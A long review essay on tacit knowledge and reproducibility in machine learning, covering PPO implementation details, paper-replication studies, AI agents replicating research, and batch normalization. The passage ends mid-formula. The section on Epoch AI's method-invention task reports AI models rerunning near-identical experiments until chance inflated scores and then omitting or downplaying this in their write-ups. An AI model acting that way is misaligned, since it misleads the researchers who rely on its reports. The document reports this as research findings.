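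Reinforcement learning shows how much a paper's description can omit. In it, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, which a simulated robot might earn by running forwards. The program's policy is a network that gives the probability of each possible action. Because the policy's actions determine what data it learns from, small early differences between runs can grow.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves differed so much that a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016, as if they came from different methods. An average of five runs can therefore mislead, but this result doesn't show how often such gaps occur, because ten runs can form two groups of five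 in 126 ways and some will differ more than others. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that none of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson's team reviewed, nor their own, used more than five seeds.

Henderson and colleagues also compared three programs for the same method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. With the same hyperparameters, the original code scored about 1,939 on HalfCheetah, a second version about 834 and OpenAI's about 205. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, OpenAI's version did about as well as the original. A researcher comparing a new method with "TRPO" could make the new method look good or bad by choosing which program to download.

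Settings that worked well for one network could work badly for another. With a newer method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), enlarging the policy network's two layers from 64 units each to 400 and 300 cut the Hopper score from 2,790 to 61. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a larger network may need a different learning rate or a different limit on each update. They also note that papers often don't report which values their authors tried.

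OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017 as a simpler successor to TRPO, and it became one of the most popular methods in the field. For each action, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and an estimate A of how much better the action turned out than expected. It then maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated limits. (This ε is not the small constant in Adam.) If ε is 0.2 and an action turned out well, the program gains nothing by making it more than 1.2 times as likely as before. Most researchers credited this clipping for PPO's success.

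Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in OpenAI's code that the PPO paper barely described or omitted. These included rescaling rewards, setting the initial weights in a particular way and reducing the learning rate during training. The researchers built a PPO without these additions and a TRPO with them, and trained at least 80 agents for each score.

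| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, plain | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO, plain | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Full PPO scores clearly higher than plain TRPO on all three simulated robots, and earlier work had in effect made this comparison. But plain PPO and plain TRPO score close to each other on two of the robots, and on Humanoid, TRPO with the extra code beats full PPO. Adding the extra code changed the scores more than switching methods did.

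The comparison slightly favours TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but gave PPO the standard one, and they gave TRPO an extra schedule. They also had enough computing power to test only four of the nine additions in every combination. Neither point supports the claim that clipping explains PPO's results. A version without clipping, for which they also searched for the best additions, scored 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, close to full PPO, though it fell well short on Walker2d. Clipping also constrains updates only weakly, because every update begins with ρ = 1, where clipping has no effect, so the first step can go past the limit.

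By 2022 the list of details had grown to 37. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) links each to the line of code responsible. Thirteen apply to every task, and the rest concern Atari games, robots, networks with memory and one special kind of action. One detail is the tiny constant in Adam, which PPO's code sets to 0.00001 instead of a common default of 0.00000001. The PPO paper does not mention it, and users of the code could not change it as an ordinary setting. It can matter because, for a weight whose gradient stays near 0.000001, Adam's step is about a tenth of the learning rate with PPO's value and nearly the full learning rate with the default.

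Another detail is a short piece of code that presses the "fire" button at the start of some Atari games. No publication describes it, and according to conversations that the list's compilers cite, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where it came from. "The official code" was also ambiguous because there were several versions. On Breakout, the version behind the paper scored about 275, a 2018 rewrite scored 114, and the last version scored 409.

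The list records what the code does, but not which details are needed. Its compilers wanted to match the original results, so they kept one change to the loss although Engstrom's team found no evidence that it helps and another group found that it hurts. They also copied a way of handling time limits even though they thought it was wrong. Published code is therefore complete in a way that no paper is, but it doesn't distinguish essential steps from accidental ones.

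The same problem occurs with language models. Companies train chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's preferences between answers. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, went through the code for OpenAI's first paper on the technique and again found important details that people often overlook. Hugging Face now tells most users to use an established library instead of writing PPO themselves, since a tiny mistake can waste days.

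### Repeating results from the paper alone

Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, studied how often a paper contains enough information for someone else to reproduce its results. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports attempts to implement 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at their authors' code. Raff made many of these attempts while writing a software library. Raff generally counted an attempt as a success if the new program confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims, and succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%).

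He recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which went with success. Ten did.

- **More success:** papers that were easy to read, specified their hyperparameters, had more tables, or were mainly experimental. Papers that needed a graphics processor also did better than average.
- **Less success:** papers with difficult algorithms, more equations per page, or mainly theoretical arguments. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one.
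- **Mixed:** the type of pseudocode (a program outline in semi-formal language) and the topic. Detailed pseudocode went with success, and so did having none, while outlines that listed terse steps and referred elsewhere did badly.

The year of publication made no measurable difference, nor did including an appendix, including a worked toy example or releasing code. Since Raff never used the released code, the last result suggests that authors who release code write papers about as complete as those by authors who don't.

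Readability was the strongest predictor, but Raff defined it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had an almost complete program, which is already close to measuring success. About one of the 26 tests would also appear significant by chance at the usual threshold. Above all, Raff made every attempt himself, so the results partly describe what he found easy.

Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, which were harder to reproduce than the others (he succeeded with 46% of them, against 68% of the rest). He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may not have caused all of the difference, because authors with sound results may be more willing to answer, and Raff suggests that a reply may also have encouraged him to keep trying. But if the missing details did matter, most authors could state them when asked.

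The 93 failures do not show that 93 papers were wrong, because the experimenter's regress applies here too. Raff says he rarely suspected false results, and one of his replications succeeded after four and a half years of intermittent work. He therefore proposes measuring how long a paper takes to replicate, instead of just calling it reproducible or not.

### AI agents that replicate papers

AI agents can repeat this test on a larger scale. In 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 recent machine learning papers without the authors' code. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded parts. The best agent in the original tests, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, doctoral students in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours.

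By August 2026 researchers were training agents specifically to replicate research. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, made 310 tasks from 100 papers by blanking out one figure at a time. An agent must run experiments to produce the missing figure, using a seventh of one processor for an hour. This is usually too little to repeat the original experiment, so the agent must decide how to shrink it while preserving what it was meant to show. A second AI system grades the attempt against a list of criteria written for that task.

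Their agent, Faraday, uses a fairly small model, with 27 billion weights, to direct a much larger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 60% of the 68 test tasks, which came from papers that apply AI to the sciences. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's. The researchers examined the cases with the largest gaps. In one, a paper claimed that an agent playing Minecraft learns skills it can reuse. Faraday had its Minecraft agent learn the skills, while Claude supplied a ready-made library containing the ones needed and so didn't test the claim.

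In a comparison by Falck and colleagues, practice taught one model something that a written list of mistakes did not teach another. They had Claude read Codex's attempts and the grader's comments, then rewrite Codex's instructions, 24 times. The final instructions named the mistakes Codex had been making, but its scores hardly improved. Faraday's model improved greatly by practising on the same tasks, although it never saw the grading criteria. Before this training it was the weakest system tested, even with Codex's help, so pairing the two models does not explain the gain. Better instructions might still have raised Codex's scores.

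The scores depend on the grader, which agreed only weakly with experts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the grader's agreement with experts was 0.19, while agreement between two experts was 0.30. Agreement is probably higher in general, because the comparison used tasks on which two versions of the grader disagreed. Still, even experts who had published research or were doing doctorates in the field often disagreed about which attempt was the better replication.

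All the agents did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included more about older papers, and that newer experiments are harder to scale down. If the first explanation is right, an agent's success with a famous paper overstates how much a reader can learn from that paper alone, because the agent may be filling the gaps from textbooks, later articles and other people's code.

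### Unwritten, secret, or learned in company

These studies give the strongest evidence for knowledge that people could have stated but did not write down, which Collins would call relational tacit knowledge. Adam's constant in PPO was in the public code but not in the paper, and Raff's correspondents could usually supply what he needed. In some cases, though, nobody has the knowledge, as with the "fire" button. Nintil describes a more serious example from outside computing. American engineers tried to remake Fogbank, a material for nuclear weapons, with the original instructions and help from people who had worked on it. It still took years and cost millions of dollars, because the original team had not known that an impurity was essential.

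Firms clearly keep secrets, but it is hard to show how much know-how those secrets contain. Raff mentions that OpenAI cited security when it withheld information and data about its model GPT-2. Hugging Face says it organised the work on BLOOM because it feared that knowledge of large models would stay within a few companies. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce one of GPT-3's published test scores through OpenAI's own interface, and suspected that OpenAI had run the test differently. These cases show that outsiders lacked something, but not whether it was a valuable method, a mundane detail of the test or, as with TRPO, which program someone happened to use. Individuals also keep things private. Nintil gives the example of an expert who will tell a caller that a promising old paper is unreliable, but would not publish the remark.

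There is least evidence for knowledge that people can learn only by working with others. Hugging Face reports that teams that train a model every few months improve much faster than teams that train one a year, but this is a practitioner's impression, and it supports learning by practice more than learning from colleagues. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* offers some evidence that working with others isn't necessary. One researcher at the firm, working mainly from open recipes in the style of SmolLM3, reproduced the main stages that turn a raw language model into a reasoning assistant, on one machine and within weeks. But the published recipes were unusually detailed, and someone able to follow them had presumably already learned a good deal from other people. A closer parallel to Collins's laser study would follow teams that have the code, the logs and the authors' answers to their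 questions, and see whether any still fail until they visit the authors.

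## How accurate practitioners' intuition is, and how much of it fits in written rules

Replication attempts show what practitioners leave out of their papers, but not how accurate their judgement is. Researchers can measure that accuracy by describing a training run to a practitioner, asking what will happen, and then carrying out the run. The practitioner can be right without giving a reason, so this test can detect knowledge that people cannot state. If someone then writes a rule that predicts equally well, at least that part of the knowledge can be put into writing.

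### Three recipes and one winner

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ArchitectureIQ*, built such a test from 500 questions. Each question describes a small artificial dataset and three training recipes, in words and in code. The test-taker must pick the recipe that will reach the lowest loss on held-back data. The researchers generated the data from formulas, for example a curve to fit or two interleaved spirals to tell apart, so nobody can answer by remembering results on a famous dataset. They trained every recipe ten times with different seeds and kept a question only if the winning recipe's worst run beat every run of the other two.

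About a third of the questions vary only the architecture, meaning the network's width, depth and layer types. Another third vary only the optimizer and its settings, and the rest vary both.

Ten machine learning researchers each answered a set of 50 questions. They averaged 51.0%, and the best of them scored 66.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The leading language models scored about 76% on all 500 questions.

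| Test-taker | Optimizer only (%) | Mixed (%) | Architecture only (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human (50 questions) | 75 | 58 | 64 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 58 | 52 | 60.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84 | 77 | 38 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86 | 81 | 61 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 85 | 58 | 76.4 |

Fifty questions give only a rough score. For someone who gets 66%, the standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 50), or about 7 points. The top score among ten people also partly reflects luck. If all ten had a true accuracy of 51%, the highest score would still average about 62%. The models' lead over the average researcher is therefore solid, but their lead over the best one is much less certain.

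Ren and colleagues stress that people can still beat models on architecture questions, reporting scores of 65% for the best human and 38% for GPT-6 Astra. But the best human answered only 22 questions and got 14 right (64%), which gives a standard error of about 10 points. GPT-6 Astra is also a poor representative of the models, since the much older GPT-4o scored 52% and Claude Opus 5 came close to the best human. The scores do show that architecture questions are hard for everyone and that newer models are not reliably better at them.

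The researchers also gave four of the models questions with two, three, five and ten recipes. Accuracy roughly followed the formula

acc(k) = a + (1 − a)/k

where k is the number of recipes. The idea is that the test-taker knows the answer to a fraction a of the questions and guesses the rest, getting one in k of those right. With three recipes, a = (3 × acc − 1)/2. A score of 76% gives (2.28 − 1)/2 = 0.64, the best human's 66% gives 0.49, and the average researcher's 51% gives about 0.27. The correction magnifies the sampling error too, so 7 points of accuracy become about 10 points of a.

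The formula fits well, though the fit includes the trivial case of a single recipe, where everyone scores 100%. It may also misdescribe what people know. Someone who can always rule out the worst of three recipes, and then guesses between the other two, scores 50%. By the formula, this person knows a quarter of the answers, but they are never sure of any. The average researcher scored almost exactly 50%. Being able to rule out bad runs would be useful in practice, even for someone who could never identify the best one.

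### Writing the intuition down

The answers to many optimizer questions depend on how far the weights can move before training ends. The runs last 256 to 2,048 steps, with learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, so a weight can move about η × T in T steps. At the lowest rate, 256 steps move it by less than 0.01, which leaves the network almost untrained. At the highest rate, the same number of steps can move it by 0.77.

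Adagrad, an older optimizer, divides each step by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Its steps therefore shrink, and after T steps at learning rate η it has moved the weights by only about 2η√T, compared with about ηT for Adam. If Adagrad runs at 0.003 and Adam at 0.0003, Adagrad moves the weights faster at first, but after 400 steps both have moved them by about 0.12, and from then on Adam has moved them further. If the run lasts 2,000 steps and neither optimizer is unstable, Adam will probably give the better result. Anyone who knows the two formulas can work this out without ever having trained a network.

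Ren and colleagues tried several ways of replacing intuition with rules. The simplest was a decision tree with at most four successive questions, mostly about which recipe has the highest learning rate or takes the largest effective steps. It scored 61.8%, well above the average researcher and close to the best one. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of 87 features of the dataset and recipes, reached 74.2%. A set of analytical rules, built around an estimate of each recipe's total effective learning rate, scored 78.2%, higher than any language model.

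The researchers measured that last figure on parts of the data held back from fitting, but these came from the same 500 questions they used to develop the rules, so the rules might score lower on new questions. They did not separately test the simplified flowchart they published.

They nevertheless infer that language models reason in ways that compact rules don't capture, because the tree and the regression scored below the best models. The evidence for this is thin, since the regression trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 11 questions out of 500, which is within sampling error. However, the regression had learned from the answers to similar questions and the language models had not.

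The most direct attempt to put the intuition into words used Claude Opus 5. In each of eight rounds, the model answered 50 new questions and named the propositions behind each answer, choosing them from its existing list or writing new ones. Correct answers raised a proposition's standing, and wrong answers lowered it. A second model merged duplicates and narrowed propositions that were too broad. The formulas for Adam and Adagrad above come from this list. Answers that relied on the main formula were right 81% of the time, compared with 65% and 63% for answers that relied on the two published propositions about architecture.

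The researchers then showed other models up to 20 of the top propositions with each test question. On a set of 50 questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 53.2% to 67.6%. The size of this gain is uncertain, because GPT-4o scored 60.2% on the full 500 questions without the list. Claude Opus 5, one of the two strongest models, made no lasting gain, as expected, since it had written the list from what it could already do.

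Still, the list did better than the written instructions in Falck and colleagues' replication study, which named an agent's mistakes and hardly improved its scores. A likely reason is that many of the list's propositions go beyond ordinary written rules by naming a quantity that the reader can calculate from the question. Many also state the range of training steps over which they should hold. The researchers did not test the list on people, which would have shown more directly whether it can substitute for experience.

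### Whether it is alchemy

Ren and colleagues conclude that intuition about training is "more like alchemy" than a scientific language. They argue that models do better in mathematics when they think for longer, because they can reason step by step. But on their own questions, longer reasoning made little difference and usually led to the same answer. Showing the models ten solved examples did not reliably help either. On the questions used for that comparison, Claude Opus 5 stayed at 70% and GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 64% to 60%.

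These results do not support such a strong conclusion. The researchers tested each level of reasoning on 50 questions, so they could easily have missed a gain of five points. Long reasoning also adds little whenever a short calculation is enough, as it is for Adam and Adagrad, and such a calculation is not alchemy. A set of explicit rules scores 78.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the view that no language exists for reasoning about these questions.

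The description suits architecture better. To compare two networks trained with the same optimizer, a test-taker must weigh width, depth, normalisation and several other features together, and no simple formula gives their combined effect. Thinking longer will not help much if nobody knows the principles to reason from. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that models lack reliable training principles more than they lack computation.

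### Ignoring the data

The best recipe can depend on the dataset, so a good judge should sometimes choose a different recipe when only the data change. To test this, the researchers looked for pairs of questions with the same three recipes but different data and different winners. In one pair, the network predicts the next symbol in random sequences, and the two datasets differ only in how predictable that symbol is.

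Someone who ignores the data will pick the same recipe both times and get at most one of the two right, so they cannot score above 50%. Thirteen models answered 25 such pairs. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 52% and got both answers right in three pairs, the number expected from random guessing. Claude Opus 5 chose the same recipe twice in all 25.

This habit does little harm to accuracy in the main test. In an earlier set of pairs where one recipe won on both datasets, models were right 81% to 95% of the time. Pairs with different winners are rare, at least under the strict rule that the winner's worst run must beat every rival's best. For one kind of dataset, a search through 13,169 sampled pairs found none. The researchers say that people also understand data too little, but report these paired results only for models.

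The tasks also differ from most people's work. The networks are tiny, and training stops so early that a recipe often wins because it learns fast, even if another would end up better. Practitioners can't tune the learning rate for each network or look at the loss curve after a few minutes, as they would in a real comparison. The filter for clear winners removes the close contests on which experts might disagree. An average of 51% is therefore weak evidence about how well these researchers judge the networks they train every day.

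### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers seldom have to rely on a single guess, because they can run an experiment, look at the result and choose the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this part of research taste, the judgement researchers use to choose problems and experiments before seeing the results. They wrote eight new tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, runs it and reports the results, which largely removes programming skill from the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used to train neural networks.

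Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, which is equivalent to reaching an expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between the eight tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the baseline.

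The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later disregarded any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. The experts' habit is easy to write down as a rule, so the model's weakness here was in not following it and had little to do with tacit knowledge.

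The tasks mostly reward skilful use of known methods. An AI labeller found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 submissions by models or in any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing method and 8% modified one.

The pair also ran a test closer to ArchitectureIQ, in which models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each experiment and the earlier results in the same attempt. They measured each error relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the last score will repeat gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation between runs keeps any method from getting below about 0.21. The best models' average error is roughly halfway between these two figures.

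Longer reasoning seemed to help in this setting, where Claude Opus 5.0 became more efficient as it spent more computation on thinking. When the researchers made it keep thinking while experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop a run. Making it keep thinking raised its efficiency by a factor of 1.38, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. A plausible reason for the difference from ArchitectureIQ is that the model had fresh results to reason about.

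In the main test, Claude Opus 5.0 also had a clear score to aim at. When the researchers hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it suggests that the main test leaves out a part of research judgement, namely deciding what to measure.

### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The published technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 processor-hours for experiments and no internet access.

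GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after a correction for its slower training. The method seems to have come from existing ones. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts contain acknowledgments that this would inflate the result. Fable barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

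The human baseline is one successful paper. Epoch AI did not give other researchers the same problem and the same 3,000 hours, and people who try to invent a training method and fail seldom publish. The test therefore shows that these models fell short of that paper, but not how often a competent researcher would match it.

Newer models that had probably read the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. This resembles the experimenter's regress, except that here an outsider knows the method works and can attribute the failure to the attempt. The Glasgow physicists who measured sapphire also failed repeatedly, but they trusted the Moscow result enough to continue. In both cases, knowing the method was not enough to carry it out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI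 research*, a blog post, also lists a lack of creativity and judgment among agents' current limits.

### Judging proposals before any results exist

Researchers have no score to improve at the start of a project. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four of them rating each proposal.

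On first reading, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The raters then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues report that agreement with researchers outside the discussion was then 68% for judgements made with strong confidence, but only 49% for all the revised judgements.

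The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, selected because one researcher was strongly confident in their choice and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. This human baseline applies to clear cases selected for agreement, not to typical proposals. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, narrowly above the 50% expected from guessing, and every other model scored within the range of chance.

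Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a high score would show only that a model shares the experts' preferences, not that those preferences are sound. The raters could often explain why they disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% someone had misread the proposal. Misreadings are easy to correct, but raters with conflicting expectations can't tell which is right just by stating them.

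Giving Claude Fable 5 the human raters' written instructions raised its score from 46% to 60%, and moving from low to maximum reasoning effort raised it from 48% to 60%. The gain from longer reasoning is another reason to doubt the argument about alchemy. If such gains showed that a field had a scientific language, judging safety proposals would be more scientific than choosing a learning rate.

### Predicting which idea wins

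Predictions about research can be checked against published results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that conference papers had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The task is to predict which method did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. (Jiaxin Wen's study is separate from the Plumbline work at Amazon.)

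Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing, judged 45 pairs. The majority vote was right on 22 of them, or 48.9%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Choosing the most accurate person for each topic in hindsight raises this to 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained for the task and equipped to search older papers scored 64.4%. It got seven more pairs right than the majority vote but only two more than the best individuals, so its lead over them could easily be luck. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, the model scored 77%.

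The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction and worked from summaries. Someone deciding whether to spend months on an idea would read more and try a small version first. But people often start with a judgement about this quick when they choose what to read further or try, and the experts' predictions were no better than chance.

GPT-4.1 scored about 51% before the team trained it. After training on 6,000 older pairs labeled only with the winner, it scored 77%. When the team instead trained it on reasoning that ended in the right answer, it scored 48%. The model had written that reasoning itself when its predictions were close to chance, so many of the arguments were probably bad and reached the right answer by luck. Good explanations might have helped. Still, the experiment shows that a predictor can become fairly accurate from outcomes alone, as practitioners may over years of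 watching runs succeed and fail.

The team also looked for simple rules that might account for the system's success. A language model proposed features that the favoured ideas might share, such as being more complex or more specialised, and 289 of these were suitable for testing. The system was right 81.3% of the time on average when a feature pointed to the winning idea, and 68.5% of the time when it pointed to the losing one. Such features may explain some of the system's accuracy, but no single one explains most of it. A combination might explain more, as the 87 features did in ArchitectureIQ.

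Some of what the system learned may be more about papers than about which methods work. Authors may tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, and a system trained on published results could learn to recognise the kind of idea that authors favour. A fairer test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects by other researchers. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%, which is less than two standard errors above chance.

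On present evidence, a written rule does about as well as the best predictors when the description of a run includes a quantity that largely determines the winner. In short runs with different optimizers, the total movement of the weights is often such a quantity. For published research ideas, the most accurate predictor is a system that Wen, Si and colleagues themselves call a black box, and none of the simple rules they tested explains its accuracy.

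## The alchemy dispute, and methods that work for other reasons than those given

Ren and colleagues compared intuition about training to alchemy, a word that had already divided the field. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an older paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Researchers then argued about how well they need to understand the methods they use. Later experiments tested whether some popular methods work for the reasons their inventors gave, or as well as their inventors reported.

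### The speech and the reply

According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), Rahimi credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and medicines, but said they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought machine learning was in a similar position, with methods that often worked for reasons nobody could explain. This worried him because people were building such systems for healthcare and public debate.

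Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before the theory of flight. He said this happens because theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He compared Rahimi's complaint to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who began its theory.

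LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous. He said this attitude had led the field to abandon neural networks for over ten years because nobody could guarantee that training one would reach a good solution, even though they worked well in many situations. Researchers had preferred methods they could prove things about, which he compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light after losing them elsewhere.

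The following week Rahimi and Recht clarified their position in *An Addendum to Alchemy*. The rigor they wanted was mainly better experiments, not more mathematical theory. They objected to research that consisted of beating benchmarks or trying things until they worked, and wanted controlled experiments like those of physicists. They asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention". They had not meant "alchemy" as an insult. Rahimi had panicked on stage and forgotten to say that batch normalization, one of the methods he discussed, worked amazingly well. They also withdrew the example of Adam's rounded β2.

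The two sides therefore agreed on more than the exchange suggests. Both wanted better understanding, and neither wanted researchers to wait for it before using a method. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post about the exchange, concludes that LeCun argued against points Rahimi did not make, but was right that tricks, evidence and theory play different roles in engineering. Rahimi and LeCun did disagree about whether the lack of explanations was a fault in the field's habits or a normal stage in its development. They also expected different kinds of explanation. Rahimi asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems". According to Synced, LeCun replied that simple theorems specific to neural networks might not exist, just as no general formula gives the motion of three bodies under gravity.

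LeCun's historical examples show that a method can be useful long before anyone has a theory of it, but not that a theory will follow, because he chose cases in which one did. Nor do they count against experiments, since engineers could measure how much coal an engine burned with and without some part before thermodynamics existed. The neglect of neural networks shows the harm of demanding proofs before use, but Rahimi and Recht were not demanding that. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, another blog post, accepts LeCun's point for practical work but argues that researchers seeking understanding can sensibly start with the simplest, best-understood cases and work outwards.

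Rahimi and several colleagues later followed the complaint with proposals. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, they recommended running basic sanity tests on an algorithm's results and deleting its parts one at a time to see whether it still works, which researchers call ablation. Engstrom and colleagues used ablation when they removed the undocumented additions from PPO.

### Batch normalization

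Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added an extra step inside the network. The step takes one number in a layer's output, collects its values for all the examples in the batch, and computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ × x̂ + β

where μ is the mean of those values, σ² is their variance and ε is a tiny constant like the one in Adam. The network learns γ and β, which let it restore whatever scale and offset it needs. (This β has nothing to do with Adam's.)

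Suppose a batch of four examples gives the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, so the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the weights that produced them were ten times as large, the values would be 20, 40, 60 and 80, but the normalized values would stay the same. Layer normalization does similar arithmetic across the numbers for a single example, so it doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

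With batch normalization, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. According to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blog post about the method's test-of-time award, training time fell from thirty days to fifteen, and eventually to three because the method allowed higher learning rates. Much of the benefit therefore came from taking larger steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit to reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Earlier layers change at every training step, so later layers have to keep adapting as the distribution of their inputs shifts. In the networks of the time, a shift could also push values into a range where a layer's output hardly responded to its input, so the gradient almost vanished. Normalizing the values should keep the distribution steadier and avoid both problems.

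Many researchers repeated this explanation before anyone had tested it properly. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt discussed it in ACM Queue's *Research for Practice* as a case of "speculation disguised as explanation", and Steinhardt admitted doing the same in two of his own papers.

### Adding the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained an image classifier without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise added after each normalization. The noise had a non-zero mean, and its mean and spread changed at every step, so the distribution of each layer's inputs kept changing.

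The noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized one and much better than the network without normalization, even though its layer inputs were less stable than the unnormalized network's. If batch normalization helped by keeping distributions steady, the noise should have removed most of the benefit.

They also measured the shift in a way more directly related to training, by comparing each layer's gradient before and after updating all the earlier layers. A large difference means that the updates to the earlier layers had made the layer's original gradient out of date. Batch normalization did not reduce this difference, and often increased it. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear functions between layers, the normalized version had far more shift than the unnormalized version, which had almost none, yet it reached a much lower loss.

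The noise experiment is strong evidence against the claim that steady means and variances cause the improvement. It can't rule out every version of the covariate shift idea, because Ioffe and Szegedy's definition doesn't specify which changes in the distribution matter. The gradient measurement tests a broader version, but Santurkar and colleagues had to define that version themselves.

### Smoother loss, and the objections

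Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that the gradient changes less as the weights move. Gradient descent uses the gradient at the start of a step, so a long step works only if that gradient is still roughly right at the end. When they moved the weights along the gradient early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less with batch normalization than without it. This would explain why networks with batch normalization tolerate higher learning rates.

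They supported the idea with a theorem about a single layer. Let g be the list of gradients for one of the layer's outputs, with one entry for each of the m examples in a batch, and let ĝ be the same list after adding batch normalization. Then

|ĝ|² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (|g|² − (sum of g)²/m − (g · x̂)²/m)

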